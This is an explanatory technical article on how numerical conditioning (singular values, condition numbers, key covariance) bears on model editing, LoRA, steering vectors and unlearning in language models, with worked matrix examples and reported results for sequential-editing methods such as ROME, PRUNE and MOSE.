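# Numerical conditioning and the effects of weight edits, steering vectors, LoRA and unlearning in language models

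## What a change to a weight matrix does

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Most of the computation in a layer is multiplying vectors by weight matrices, which are tables of numbers set during training. Retraining a whole model takes a lot of computation, so researchers have developed ways to change a trained model with less. Model editing rewrites a fact by altering one matrix. Activation steering adds a fixed steering vector to the model's intermediate vectors, called activations, as it runs. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original matrices unchanged and trains pairs of thin matrices whose products are added to them. Unlearning changes the weights to remove chosen knowledge or capabilities while keeping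 the rest.

Two interventions at different places in a model rarely differ only in place. One matrix may stretch some inputs far more than others, the vectors that ordinary text produces may vary a great deal in a few directions and hardly at all in the rest, and the changes themselves differ in size and shape. These properties, loosely grouped as numerical conditioning, might account for some of the results that researchers usually credit to localization, which means finding the layer, attention head or direction responsible for a behavior. A two-by-two matrix is enough to show the linear algebra needed to judge this.

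### Keys, values and singular values

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each transformer layer has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward module, which processes each token separately. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats the second matrix of the feed-forward module as a memory. Its input vector is a key, such as the vector at the last token of "Space Needle", and its output vector is a value, from which later layers can produce "Seattle". These are different from the keys and values in attention modules. A single matrix $W$ holds many such pairs at once, in the sense that $Wk$ is close to the right value for every key $k$. Any weight matrix can be described this way.

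Take

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

$W$ maps the key $(0.71,\,0.71)$, of length 1, to $(2.12,\,6.36)$, of length 6.71. It maps the perpendicular key $(0.71,\,-0.71)$ to $(2.12,\,-0.71)$, of length 2.24. The two outputs are also perpendicular, and every key of length 1 has an output with length between 2.24 and 6.71. These two lengths, exactly $\sqrt5$ and $\sqrt{45}$, are the singular values of $W$, and together they form its spectrum.

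Every matrix has a singular value decomposition, which Higham (2020), in *What Is the Singular Value Decomposition?*, writes as a sum, $W=\sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$, with the singular values $\sigma_i$ in decreasing order. Each term takes the component of the key along the input direction $v_i$, multiplies it by $\sigma_i$, and outputs the result along $u_i$. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, treat each term in the feed-forward matrices of LLaMA3-8B as a separate mapping from input to output. The dominant directions are those with the largest singular values.

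The rank of a matrix is the number of nonzero singular values, here 2. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, here 6.71, and equals the length of the longest output the matrix can produce from a key of length 1. The Frobenius norm measures the matrix's total size and is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, here $\sqrt{45+5}=7.07$. The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest nonzero one, here exactly 3. A matrix with a large condition number is called ill-conditioned.

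Rank is a blunt measure, since a singular value of 0.0001 counts as much as one of 1,000. Effective rank corrects for this by asking over how many directions the energy (the squared singular values) really spreads. A common version is the participation ratio. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) gives it for the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix; for a weight matrix, squared singular values take their place:

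$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\sigma_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^4}.$$

For the example this is $2500/2050$, or about 1.22, so the change has rank 2 but effectively acts along little more than one direction. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) rewrites the participation ratio as the rank divided by $1+s^2/\mu^2$, where $\mu$ and $s^2$ are the mean and variance of the nonzero squared singular values. The ratio therefore falls below the rank as these values become more uneven. Here it is $2/1.64$.

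Other formulas for the same purpose give different numbers. Stable rank, the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm, is 1.11 for this matrix, and a version that uses the entropy of the energy shares gives 1.38. The definition of "energy" also varies. Zhang and colleagues add up the singular values without squaring them, which would give the first direction in the example 75 percent of the energy instead of 90. Figures from two papers are comparable only if both use the same formula and the same definition of energy.

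The spectrum of the weights can help predict damage, though not very well without the inputs. In *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, Xu (2026) compressed Qwen3 and Gemma3 models by replacing matrices with low-rank approximations. When the compression method accounted for the typical size of the inputs, the product of the average stable rank and the share of parameters kept predicted the loss of accuracy well, with held-out correlations of 0.89 for attention layers and 0.84 for feed-forward layers. With plain truncation of the singular value decomposition, the best overall formula reached a correlation of only 0.28.

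### Covariance and whitening

The key covariance $C$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over the input vectors (keys) that ordinary text produces. It is symmetric, so it stretches a set of perpendicular directions (its eigenvectors) by factors called eigenvalues, without turning them. A large eigenvalue means that the model's keys tend to have large components along that eigenvector. Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text without subtracting the mean key. If the keys have a large component in common, the leading eigenvector then points mostly along the average key. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* reports that the mean direction similarly dominates the uncentered spectrum of text embeddings.

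Suppose the keys have two coordinates and $C$ has 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal. The first coordinate of a typical key is then about ten times as large as the second. Whitening removes this difference in scale by multiplying each key by $C^{-1/2}$, the inverse square root of $C$, which here leaves the first coordinate unchanged and multiplies the second by 10. The whitened keys have the same average square in every direction, which would be the variance if the mean had been subtracted. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, point out that whitening is not unique, because any rotation of whitened data is still white. The choice of rotation changes the individual coordinates of the whitened vectors but not their lengths or the angles between them.

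### Three meanings of "conditioning"

The word has three uses in this literature, and a large condition number has different consequences under each.

**Sensitivity to rounding.** Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. As a rule of thumb, solving a linear system with a condition number of 1,000 can lose three significant digits. Double precision has about sixteen, so about thirteen would remain. The 16-bit format common for language model weights has between two and three, so the result could have no correct digits. Gleich (2016), in *Conditioning and Stability*, distinguishes this sensitivity, which is a property of the problem, from stability, which concerns the errors that the algorithm itself introduces.

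A running model multiplies by its weight matrices rather than inverting them, and the sensitivity of multiplication depends on the key. *What Is a Condition Number?* (Higham, 2020) gives a general formula that reduces here to $\sigma_1\|k\|/\|Wk\|$. For the example matrix, this sensitivity is 1 when the key lies along the first input direction and 3 when it lies along the second. The condition number is the largest value of this sensitivity over all keys.

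**Sensitivity to errors in estimated data.** Errors in estimated data can distort an edit even when the arithmetic is exact. The edit of Meng and colleagues uses the inverse of $C$, which is estimated from a finite sample of text. Suppose the true eigenvalues of $C$ are 1 and 0.01, but the sample gives 0.009 for the smaller one. The error is 0.1 percent of the size of the matrix, but the largest eigenvalue of the inverse rises from 100 to 111, an error of 11 percent. By Higham's bound, a small relative error in a matrix can grow in its inverse by at most about the condition number, which is 100 here. Not every error grows this much, and one of the same size in the larger eigenvalue would hardly change the inverse. The standard remedy is to add a ridge term, a multiple of the identity matrix, before inverting. Adding 0.04 to both eigenvalues reduces the 11 percent error to 2 percent, but the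 result solves a slightly different problem.

**Spread of the spectrum.** The condition number here only describes how spread out a matrix's singular values are, since no linear system is being solved. *MLoRA* (Liu, 2026) uses it this way, alongside stable rank and effective rank, to describe LoRA updates to image classifiers that learn one task after another. The updates kept their full rank, but their energy became concentrated in a few directions.

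For this last purpose the condition number is a poor choice on its own, since it depends only on the largest and smallest singular values. A matrix with singular values 10, 10, 10 and 0.001 has a condition number of 10,000 and a participation ratio of 3. One with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1 has a condition number of only 10, but its effect is almost entirely in one direction (participation ratio 1.06). A claim that an intervention is "ill-conditioned" therefore means little unless the reader knows which matrix was measured and which formula was used.

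### The common form of the four interventions

A rank-one edit adds $ba^\top$ to the matrix, where $a$ is the read direction and $b$ the write direction. The output for a key $k$ then changes by $b\,(a\cdot k)$. Keys perpendicular to $a$ notice nothing. In the example, let $a=(0,1)$ and $b=(2,0)$:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&2\\4&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

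The key $(1,0)$ still gives $(3,4)$, while $(0,1)$ now gives $(2,5)$ instead of $(0,5)$. The edit raises the condition number from 3 to about 7.6. An edit with the opposite sign has the same norm and read direction but lowers the condition number from 3 to about 1.8. In ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method of Meng and colleagues, $a$ depends on the subject's key and the inverse of $C$, and $b$ depends on the gap between the old value and the desired one.

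LoRA (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes the original matrix and adds several such terms as a product $BA$, in which $A$ has $r$ rows and $B$ has $r$ columns. Each row of $A$ is a read direction, and the matching column of $B$ is a write direction. Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the product is zero at first, and a constant divided by $r$ scales its effect. On GPT-3, a rank of one or two could suffice for matrices whose full rank was 12,288. The rank of $BA$ is at most $r$, but its effective rank can be well below that because ordinary training doesn't force the read directions to be perpendicular or the terms to be equally large.

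A steering vector $s$ changes activations and leaves the weight matrices as they were, but *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that it amounts to a change of bias, the constant vector that a layer adds after multiplying by its matrix $W$. If we extend every key with a last coordinate that always equals 1, and append the bias to $W$ as an extra column, then adding $s$ to that column is a rank-one change. Its write direction is $s$, which can be any vector, but its read direction is fixed to the constant coordinate, so it adds the same vector to every token wherever it applies.

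Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, describe LoRA with $r=1$ as steering with a strength that varies with the input. Some methods called steering also let the added vector depend on the activation, as *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) notes, and the bias argument does not cover those methods.

Researchers usually estimate a steering vector as a difference in means, which is the average activation on prompts that express a concept minus the average on prompts that do not. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) traces this method to a simpler one that used single pairs such as "Love" and "Hate". Researchers compute a candidate vector at each layer and token position, and according to *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), they often keep the one with the strongest or most interpretable effect.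 When they do, the choice of layer and position already depends on the effect observed.

Gradient-based unlearning trains the model to do worse on the text it should forget, usually while holding its performance on other text. For a single matrix, the gradient at one token is the error (the derivative of the loss with respect to the matrix's output) times the transposed key. A training step therefore adds a sum of rank-one changes, each with its token's key as read direction. If the keys lie mostly in a few directions, so does the update. With optimizers that rescale each weight separately, such as Adam, the update no longer has exactly this structure.

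| Intervention | Change to the matrix | Change to the output for key $k$ | Highest possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-one edit | $ba^\top$ | $b\,(a\cdot k)$ | 1 |
| LoRA | $\sum_{i=1}^{r} b_i a_i^\top$ | $\sum_{i=1}^{r} b_i\,(a_i\cdot k)$ | $r$ |
| Steering vector | $s$, added to the bias column | $s$ | 1 |
| Unlearning step | $\eta\sum_t e_t k_t^\top$ | $\eta\sum_t e_t\,(k_t\cdot k)$ | number of tokens $t$ |

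(In the last row $e_t$ is the error at token $t$, and $\eta$ is the step size, with its sign chosen to raise the loss.)

Writing different interventions in a common form lets researchers vary their strength on the same scale. Xu, Wu and colleagues did this for steering vectors, LoRA and direct weight updates on Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. All three methods produced curves with similar shapes. The model's preference for the target concept rose roughly linearly at low strength and then flattened, while its ability to produce coherent, relevant text was best near zero strength and fell in either direction away from it. Two interventions compared at arbitrary strengths may therefore differ only because of their strengths.

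### Locating first, then intervening

Causal tracing is the best-known way to choose where to edit. Meng and colleagues ran the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". After a normal run, they added noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which usually kept the model from giving the right answer. In the third run they kept the noise but restored one internal vector to its value from the normal run. This is a mediation analysis that treats the internal vector as the link between subject and answer, and the recovery in the probability of the right answer is that vector's indirect effect. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the noise lowered this probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Feed-forward modules at that token position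 contributed up to 6.6 points and attention modules only 1.6, which is why ROME edits a feed-forward matrix in the middle layers.

Probing uses a small classifier, called a probe, to test whether activations contain particular information, whereas tracing measures the effects of activations. Wang and Veitch repeated an earlier experiment on truthfulness by training a probe on each of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads to distinguish true answers from false ones. They then selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and steered them using a difference in means.

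In both procedures, researchers finish by intervening at the chosen place, and if the behavior changes as expected, they count that as evidence for the localization. As Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) spell out in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, this practice assumes that the component responsible for a behavior is also the one to edit. The practice remains standard, although *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) expresses doubt that it helps and describes causal tracing as the computationally demanding step of the pipeline.

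### Efficacy, generalization, locality and side effects

Efficacy is success on the edit's own prompt, generalization is success on paraphrases of that prompt, and locality (also called specificity) is how well answers about other subjects are preserved. Meng and colleagues built the CounterFact dataset, 21,919 false facts with paraphrases and prompts about similar subjects, to measure all three. A single measure is not enough because an editor can do well on one and badly on another. On GPT-2 XL, plain fine-tuning of one layer reached 100 percent efficacy and 88 percent generalization, but the edited model preferred the correct answer for neighboring subjects in only 40 percent of cases, down from 78 percent before the edit. Limiting the size of the weight changes raised locality to 70 percent but lowered generalization to 49 percent. ROME scored 100 percent on efficacy, 96 percent on generalization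 and 75 percent on locality. The test prompts also have to be close to the edit. On an older benchmark with randomly drawn unrelated facts, every editor scored between 23 and 25 percent on locality, much like the unedited model.

Hase and colleagues measure an edit's efficacy as the increase in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible increase. An edit that raises that probability from 0.10 to 0.55 scores 0.5.

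Side effects are broader damage to fluency, reasoning or general knowledge. Zhang and colleagues measure them with GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, after thousands of consecutive edits. For steering, efficacy means a shift in the intended behavior, and the main side effect is incoherent text. For unlearning, efficacy means that the chosen knowledge is gone, even when someone rephrases the question. Locality means that neighboring knowledge remains.

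### What it would take for conditioning to be a hidden variable

Suppose an edit succeeds at the layer that causal tracing picked and fails at another. Conditioning is a hidden variable in this comparison if it differs between the two edits, the difference affects the outcome, and the experimenters did not control for it. How much this weakens the claim about localization depends on how conditioning relates to the choice of layer.

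The heads selected by probing could steer better because of a confounder, a common cause of their selection and their success. Wang and Veitch describe a candidate. Their probes and steering vectors come from the same activations, so a head whose activations separate true from false poorly gets both a low probing score and a noisy steering vector. The selected heads would then steer better even if they had no special role in truthfulness, and their advantage should disappear once every head gets an equally good vector.

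Conditioning may mediate the effect of layer choice on an edit's outcome. The layer determines which covariance matrix the edit must invert, and a well-conditioned matrix may make the edit cleaner. The layer would then be a better place to edit because of the covariance of its inputs. The edit's success would not be evidence that the fact is stored there.

Conditioning might also affect an intervention's success independently of how researchers choose where to intervene. The norm of a steering vector would be an example if it varied across heads independently of the probing score. Such variation adds scatter and can produce a difference by chance in a small experiment, but it cannot explain why interventions on located components would do better on average.

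Statistical adjustment does not show whether conditioning is a confounder or a mediator, because holding it equal shrinks the selected location's advantage in both cases. An experiment can change the conditioning at a fixed location, with a ridge term or by whitening, to test whether it affects the outcome at all. Repeating the localization on the altered activations then tests whether the score used to select the location also changes, as it should if conditioning is a confounder. A more common safeguard, which takes less work, is a matched control, an intervention of the same norm, rank or number of modules at another location. This rules out only the matched properties as explanations, and two interventions with the same norm can still have different spectra.

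## The condition number of the edited weight matrix

An editing method that handles a single fact well can still ruin a model when applied repeatedly. After about a hundred edits, the model begins to lose earlier edits and unrelated facts, and eventually it fails at simple tasks. In *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) attribute this damage to the growing condition number of the edited matrix. They call this growth the bottleneck of repeated editing and propose PRUNE, a method that limits it. Theirs is the most explicit claim in the editing literature that conditioning causes the damage.

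### The perturbation bound

Suppose $W$ stores a pair $Wk=v$ unrelated to an edit that adds $\Delta W$ to $W$. Ma and colleagues hold $v$ fixed and ask how far the key would have to move for the edited matrix to return $v$ again. They take the old key to be $W^\dagger v$, where $W^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$, which gives the shortest key that $W$ maps to $v$. The new key is the shortest one that the edited matrix $W+\Delta W$ maps to $v$.

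Their theorem limits the distance between these two keys. In general it has three terms, but the third is zero for the matrices they edit, which have full rank and fewer outputs than inputs. That leaves

$$\frac{\|\Delta k\|}{\|k\|}\;\le\;\hat\kappa\,\frac{\|E_1\|}{\|W\|}+\Psi\!\left(\hat\kappa\,\frac{\|E_2\|}{\|W\|}\right),\qquad \Psi(x)=\frac{x}{\sqrt{1+x^2}},$$

with spectral norms throughout. $E_1$ is the part of the update that reads input directions $W$ responds to, and $E_2$ is the part that reads directions $W$ ignores. The factor $\hat\kappa$ equals $\|W\|/s$, where $s$ is the smallest singular value of the edited matrix on the directions $W$ responds to. By a further theorem, $\hat\kappa$ is at most $\kappa/\gamma$, where $\kappa$ is the condition number of $W$ and $\gamma=1-\kappa\|E_1\|/\|W\|$ has to be positive. A larger condition number therefore permits a larger displacement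 of the key. Ma and colleagues infer that the 201st edit is likely to disturb the model much more than the first.

Some of the assumptions fit a language model badly. Editing one layer doesn't change the keys of unrelated facts at that layer, because the earlier layers are unchanged. The value for a key $k$ changes by exactly $\Delta W k$, which has norm at most $\|\Delta W\|\|k\|$ whatever the condition number of $W$. The condition number matters only in the worst case, when the change is measured relative to the old value and the key lies along the input direction with the smallest nonzero singular value of $W$.

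Real keys are also not the shortest vectors that produce their values. The matrix that editors change in LLaMA-3-8B maps 14,336 inputs to 4,096 outputs, so at least 10,240 independent input directions have no effect on its output. A key can have a large component in these directions. If an edit acts on that component, it changes the value in a way that a theorem about shortest keys does not cover.

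The theorem also requires an "acute" perturbation, roughly one that keeps the rank of the matrix and turns none of its directions by a full right angle. $\gamma$ is positive only if $\|E_1\|$ is below the *smallest* singular value of $W$. In a footnote, Ma and colleagues checked that their updates were much smaller than the largest singular value, which is a far weaker condition. Ten ROME updates on LLaMA-2 added up to a matrix with spectral norm 7.25, so at least one of them had a norm of 0.725 or more. The plot axes in the 2025 conference version by Ma, Wang and colleagues suggest that the smallest singular value of the edited matrix is around 0.5. The bound may therefore stop applying within the first few edits, depending on how much of each update falls in $E_1$.

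A bigger problem is that the largest singular value cancels out. Since $\hat\kappa/\|W\|=1/s$, the right-hand side equals $\|E_1\|/s+\Psi(\|E_2\|/s)$. For an update with $\|E_1\|=0.1$, a matrix with singular values 10 and 1 has a condition number of 10 and a relative update size of 0.01. If the singular values are 100 and 1, these become 100 and 0.001. The product is 0.1 both times. So if the condition number rises only because the top singular value grows, the bound for the next edit doesn't change unless the edits get bigger.

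Even if the bound did rise, it would only allow more damage, without showing that any occurs. For example, suppose $W$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, and an edit raises the 100 to 100.5. The bound allows the key to move by 50 percent of its length, but no key moves by more than 0.5 percent, and a key along the second coordinate doesn't move at all. Another classical perturbation bound is too loose to rule anything out on real LoRA updates.

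### What grows during repeated editing

The measurements are more informative than the theorem. Ma and colleagues ran the editors ROME, MEMIT and MEND. MEMIT is a successor of ROME that spreads edits over several layers, and MEND trains an auxiliary network to turn fine-tuning gradients into weight updates. They edited GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-2 (7B) and LLaMA-3 (8B) one fact at a time, but did not run MEND on LLaMA-3. They then tested the final model on all the edits made up to that point and on four general tasks: arithmetic word problems, summarization, question answering and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another).

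The spectra come from experiments with LLaMA-2 and CounterFact. For editors that changed several layers, they show one of those layers, chosen at random. The largest singular value of the summed updates grew as follows.

| Editor | 10 edits | 50 edits | 100 edits | 200 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 7.25 | 11.38 | 15.62 | 57.61 |
| MEMIT | 7.46 | 15.63 | 23.39 | 935 |
| MEND | 14.08 | 75.53 | 127.89 | 191.04 |

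The condition number of the edited matrix rose because its largest singular value grew while its smallest barely changed. The plot axes extend to about 200 for ROME, 250 for MEND and 600 for MEMIT. Condition numbers in the hundreds do not cause arithmetic precision problems in a model that never inverts the matrix.

Because the denominator is nearly constant, the condition number is nearly proportional to the spectral norm, so we cannot tell from these runs whether a model suffers from a high ratio or from a large top singular value. Ma and colleagues also plotted the condition number against task performance and found that steep rises in the condition number often accompany rapid declines in performance. But almost any quantity that grows as edits accumulate, including the number of edits, would give a similar plot.

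When edited with ZsRE, a question-answering dataset of true facts, LLaMA-2 kept its general abilities through about 50 edits with ROME or MEMIT, but lost them noticeably past 100. With MEND, it deteriorated within 20 edits. After 300 MEMIT edits, both LLaMA models scored near zero on the general tasks, while GPT-2 XL was largely unaffected. If conditioning is the bottleneck, the condition number should have stayed low in GPT-2 XL, but Ma and colleagues plotted it only for LLaMA-2, so their results don't test this.

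### Shrinking the update

PRUNE adds up all the updates made so far and computes the singular value decomposition of the sum. It keeps every singular value that is no larger than $\sigma_{\max}$, the largest one of the original matrix. A larger value $\hat\sigma$ becomes

$$\sigma_{\max}+\log_\alpha\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sigma_{\max}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the shrinkage. If $\sigma_{\max}$ were 20, the 935 that MEMIT reached would shrink to about 24 with $\alpha=e$, the setting for MEMIT on LLaMA-2. The singular directions stay the same. Nothing in the formula refers to the smallest singular value, so PRUNE is really a cap on the size of the update, and the lower condition number is a by-product.

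After 100 MEMIT edits from ZsRE, LLaMA-2 scored near zero on the general tasks without PRUNE's cap, but about as well as the unedited model with it. PRUNE helped MEND less, extending its useful range only to 20 edits. A milder version that halves the excess over $\sigma_{\max}$ worked noticeably worse after many edits.

Ma and colleagues also edited LLaMA-2 with ROME on ConceptEdit, a dataset that changes the definitions of concepts rather than single facts. Each cell gives the score in percent for ROME alone, then for ROME with PRUNE.

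| Edits | Word problems | Question answering | Inference | Efficacy | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75.1 / 89.4 | 6.5 / 23.4 | 24.7 / 63.5 | 49.2 / 75.7 | 35.7 / 71.7 |
| 50 | 20.7 / 85.2 | 1.5 / 25.3 | 0.7 / 50.5 | 55.4 / 56.5 | 19.9 / 73.2 |
| 100 | 12.3 / 90.8 | 0.8 / 21.5 | 0 / 53.2 | 28.3 / 46.2 | 5.7 / 64.1 |
| 200 | 0 / 72.9 | 0 / 22.2 | 0 / 46.2 | 10.1 / 35.8 | 5.3 / 46.7 |

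The word problems came with a hint in the prompt, which probably explains why a 7-billion-parameter model scored so high. The inference task has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50. From 50 edits on, PRUNE keeps the model at that level, so the model still answers in the right form but may not be able to do the task. The gains on word problems and question answering are better evidence that PRUNE preserves the model's abilities. However, the edits become less reliable as more are made, and after 200 only about a third still work.

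Applying PRUNE several times during the sequence works better than applying it once at the end. On GPT-2 XL after 500 ROME edits from CounterFact, this raised efficacy from 57 to 85 percent and generalization from 46 to 79 percent. Intervening early may help because later edits work less well once the matrix has grown large. This result fits a problem with the matrix's size at least as well as a problem with its conditioning.

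### Where the condition number misleads

To illustrate what the condition number measures, let $W$ be a $2 \times 2$ diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 1. Its condition number is 10.

If $W$ is diagonal with entries 10 and 1, an edit that changes the 10 to 100 raises the condition number from 10 to 100. $W$ still maps the key $(0,1)$ to the value $(0,1)$, so whatever it stored along the second coordinate is intact. The edit can still cause problems for keys that mix the two coordinates. The value of $(1,1)$ changes from $(10,1)$ to $(100,1)$, and if a later layer normalizes this vector to length 1, the second coordinate drops from 0.10 to 0.01. Changing the 1 to 0.1 instead would also raise the condition number to 100, but it would weaken the second coordinate and leave the first unchanged, so the condition number alone would not distinguish the two edits.

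Now leave the singular values alone and rotate the inputs by a right angle before applying $W$:

$$\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&-10\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The condition number is still 10 and the Frobenius norm is still $\sqrt{101}$, but every nonzero key now has a different value, so the matrix has lost everything it stored. For example, the key $(1,0)$ now gives $(0,1)$ instead of $(10,0)$.

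The condition number can also change while the model does exactly what it did before. LLaMA models have gated feed-forward modules. Two matrices, the gate and the up-projection, each multiply the module's input, and the module applies a nonlinear function to the gate's output and multiplies the two results coordinate by coordinate. The product is the key, and the down-projection, which is the matrix that editors change, turns it into the value. Multiply one row of the up-projection by 10 and divide the matching column of the down-projection by 10. That coordinate of the key grows tenfold, the down-projection undoes the growth, and the output is the same for every input. If the down-projection was our $W$, rescaling its first column this way lowers its condition number from 10 to 1. The opposite rescaling raises it to 100. (GPT-2 XL has no separate up-projection, and its nonlinear function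 rules out this exact trade.)

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, tried a related change on small image classifiers, multiplying a hidden representation by an invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse. When the matrix had a condition number of 20, every prediction stayed the same, but the nearest neighbor changed for more than a third of the representations.

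If the rescaling is a diagonal matrix $D$, each key $k$ becomes $Dk$, the down-projection $W$ becomes $WD^{-1}$ and the key covariance $C$ becomes $DCD$. Without a ridge term, ROME's update $\Delta W$ becomes $\Delta W D^{-1}$, which has the same effect on the rescaled keys as $\Delta W$ had on the original ones. The same edit therefore damages both models equally even though their condition numbers differ, so the condition number of $W$ cannot be what determines the damage. PRUNE would treat the two models differently, because the singular values it shrinks depend on the scaling.

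One defense of the condition number is that training does not pick scalings arbitrarily. Weight decay, for example, penalizes large weights and so discourages very uneven scalings. The condition number might therefore still predict damage reasonably well among models trained in similar ways, though as a symptom rather than a cause.

### Editing by rotation

*Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), by a group that overlaps with the one behind PRUNE, goes further and keeps all the singular values fixed. Its method, MOSE, multiplies $W$ from the left by an orthogonal matrix $R$ (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) instead of adding an update. Since $R$ preserves lengths, $RW$ has the same singular values as $W$, and so the same norm and condition number.

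To find $R$, MOSE solves

$$\min_R\;\lambda\|RWK_0-WK_0\|_F^2+\|RWK_E-V_E\|_F^2,$$

where the columns of $K_0$ are keys to preserve, the columns of $K_E$ are the keys of the new facts, and those of $V_E$ are the desired values. This is a Procrustes problem, the standard task of rotating one set of points onto another. Put the old values $\sqrt\lambda\,WK_0$ and $WK_E$ side by side in a matrix $A$, and the targets $\sqrt\lambda\,WK_0$ and $V_E$ in a matrix $B$. If $BA^\top=U\Sigma V^\top$ is a singular value decomposition, the best rotation is $R=UV^\top$. A rotation cannot make a value longer or shorter, so MOSE reaches a target exactly only if it is as long as the old value.

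After 4,000 single edits from CounterFact on LLaMA3-8B, Xu, Ma and colleagues report the following scores. What they call reliability is efficacy.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MEMIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| PRUNE | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| MOSE | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

AlphaEdit restricts updates to directions in which the preserved keys have very small components. On average, MOSE improved editing performance by 12 percent over existing methods and retained about 96 percent of the models' general abilities.

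To motivate the method, Xu, Ma and colleagues multiplied the matrix by a random orthogonal matrix at every step and plotted the norm and condition number of the result. Both stayed flat, which they present as a sign of stability. But random rotations scramble the stored values, much as rotating the inputs did in the small example, and both measures would stay flat even if the model could no longer answer any question. Fixed singular values are therefore not enough to preserve old knowledge, and MOSE has to protect it through the $\lambda$ term, which penalizes any change to the preserved values.

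MOSE also differs from its competitors in which layers it edits. For each fact, it selects a layer using a score based partly on how strongly the layer responds, then edits that layer and its two neighbors. The ablation study varies only this choice. Editing a layer fixed in advance did worst, editing the selected layer did better, and editing the selected layer with its neighbors did best. No experiment removes the orthogonality and keeps the rest, so some of MOSE's advantage may come from choosing layers. The results also don't separate the effect of the norm from that of the condition number.

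### Norm or condition number?

Work on the growth of weights during editing points toward size. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, start from the simplest rank-one edit, with the identity matrix in place of $C$. Such an edit replaces the response to one key and leaves perpendicular keys alone, so the squared Frobenius norm changes by a simple amount:

$$\|W_n\|_F^2=\|W_{n-1}\|_F^2+\frac{\|v_{\text{new}}\|^2-\|v_{\text{old}}\|^2}{\|k\|^2}.$$

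The matrix's norm grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one. In their measurements, the squared lengths of both values rose roughly in proportion to the squared norm of the matrix, and the new values rose faster. A larger matrix thus leads to longer new values, which enlarge it further, so the norm grows roughly exponentially. They observed this growth with MEMIT on Llama-3 and GPT-J. Later edits therefore do get bigger, which the argument from the perturbation bound had not established. In GPT-J, Zhang and colleagues saw the norm of one edited matrix rise from 105.51 to 20,946.66 over 10,000 edits, and restrained the growth by protecting the matrix's dominant singular directions.

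Liu, Zhu and colleagues propose Norm-Anchor Scaling as a remedy. It rescales each new value to a fixed length, the typical length of new values in the unedited model, before the editor writes it. Over long sequences of edits on Llama-3, the method reached 98 percent efficacy on CounterFact and 93 percent on ZsRE. PRUNE scored 50 percent on CounterFact, no better than choosing at random between the old and new answers, and zero on ZsRE.

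That is a much worse result for PRUNE than Xu, Ma and colleagues report after 4,000 edits. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found that PRUNE and three similar repairs postponed collapse by only a few hundred edits when added to a version of AlphaEdit that ignores earlier edits. The choice of base editor, or how often PRUNE ran, may explain why these results differ. In any case, PRUNE's good result in the MOSE comparison does not reliably show how much a lower condition number helps.

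Liu, Liu and colleagues slow the growth of the norm in another way, with one-at-a-time updates that give the same matrix as solving for all edits jointly. Their upper bound on the norm grows linearly with the number of edits if each edit is computed without the earlier ones, grows logarithmically if each protects the keys of earlier edits, and is constant for the joint solution. Here the measured norms followed the same order as the bounds. On Qwen3-8B, the norms of the five edited matrices rose by 4 to 25 percent from the 1,000th to the 10,000th CounterFact edit. Efficacy fell from 98.8 to 91.3 percent, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 72.5 to 70.5 percent.

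Their implementation also gives a rare example of rounding errors visibly degrading edits. In exact arithmetic, updating an inverse matrix recursively gives the same edits as recomputing everything from the original weights. In 32-bit arithmetic, the recursive version reached only 81.2 percent efficacy after 10,000 edits, compared with 91.3 percent for the recomputed version. However, the matrix being inverted is the matrix of accumulated keys, not the edited weight matrix.

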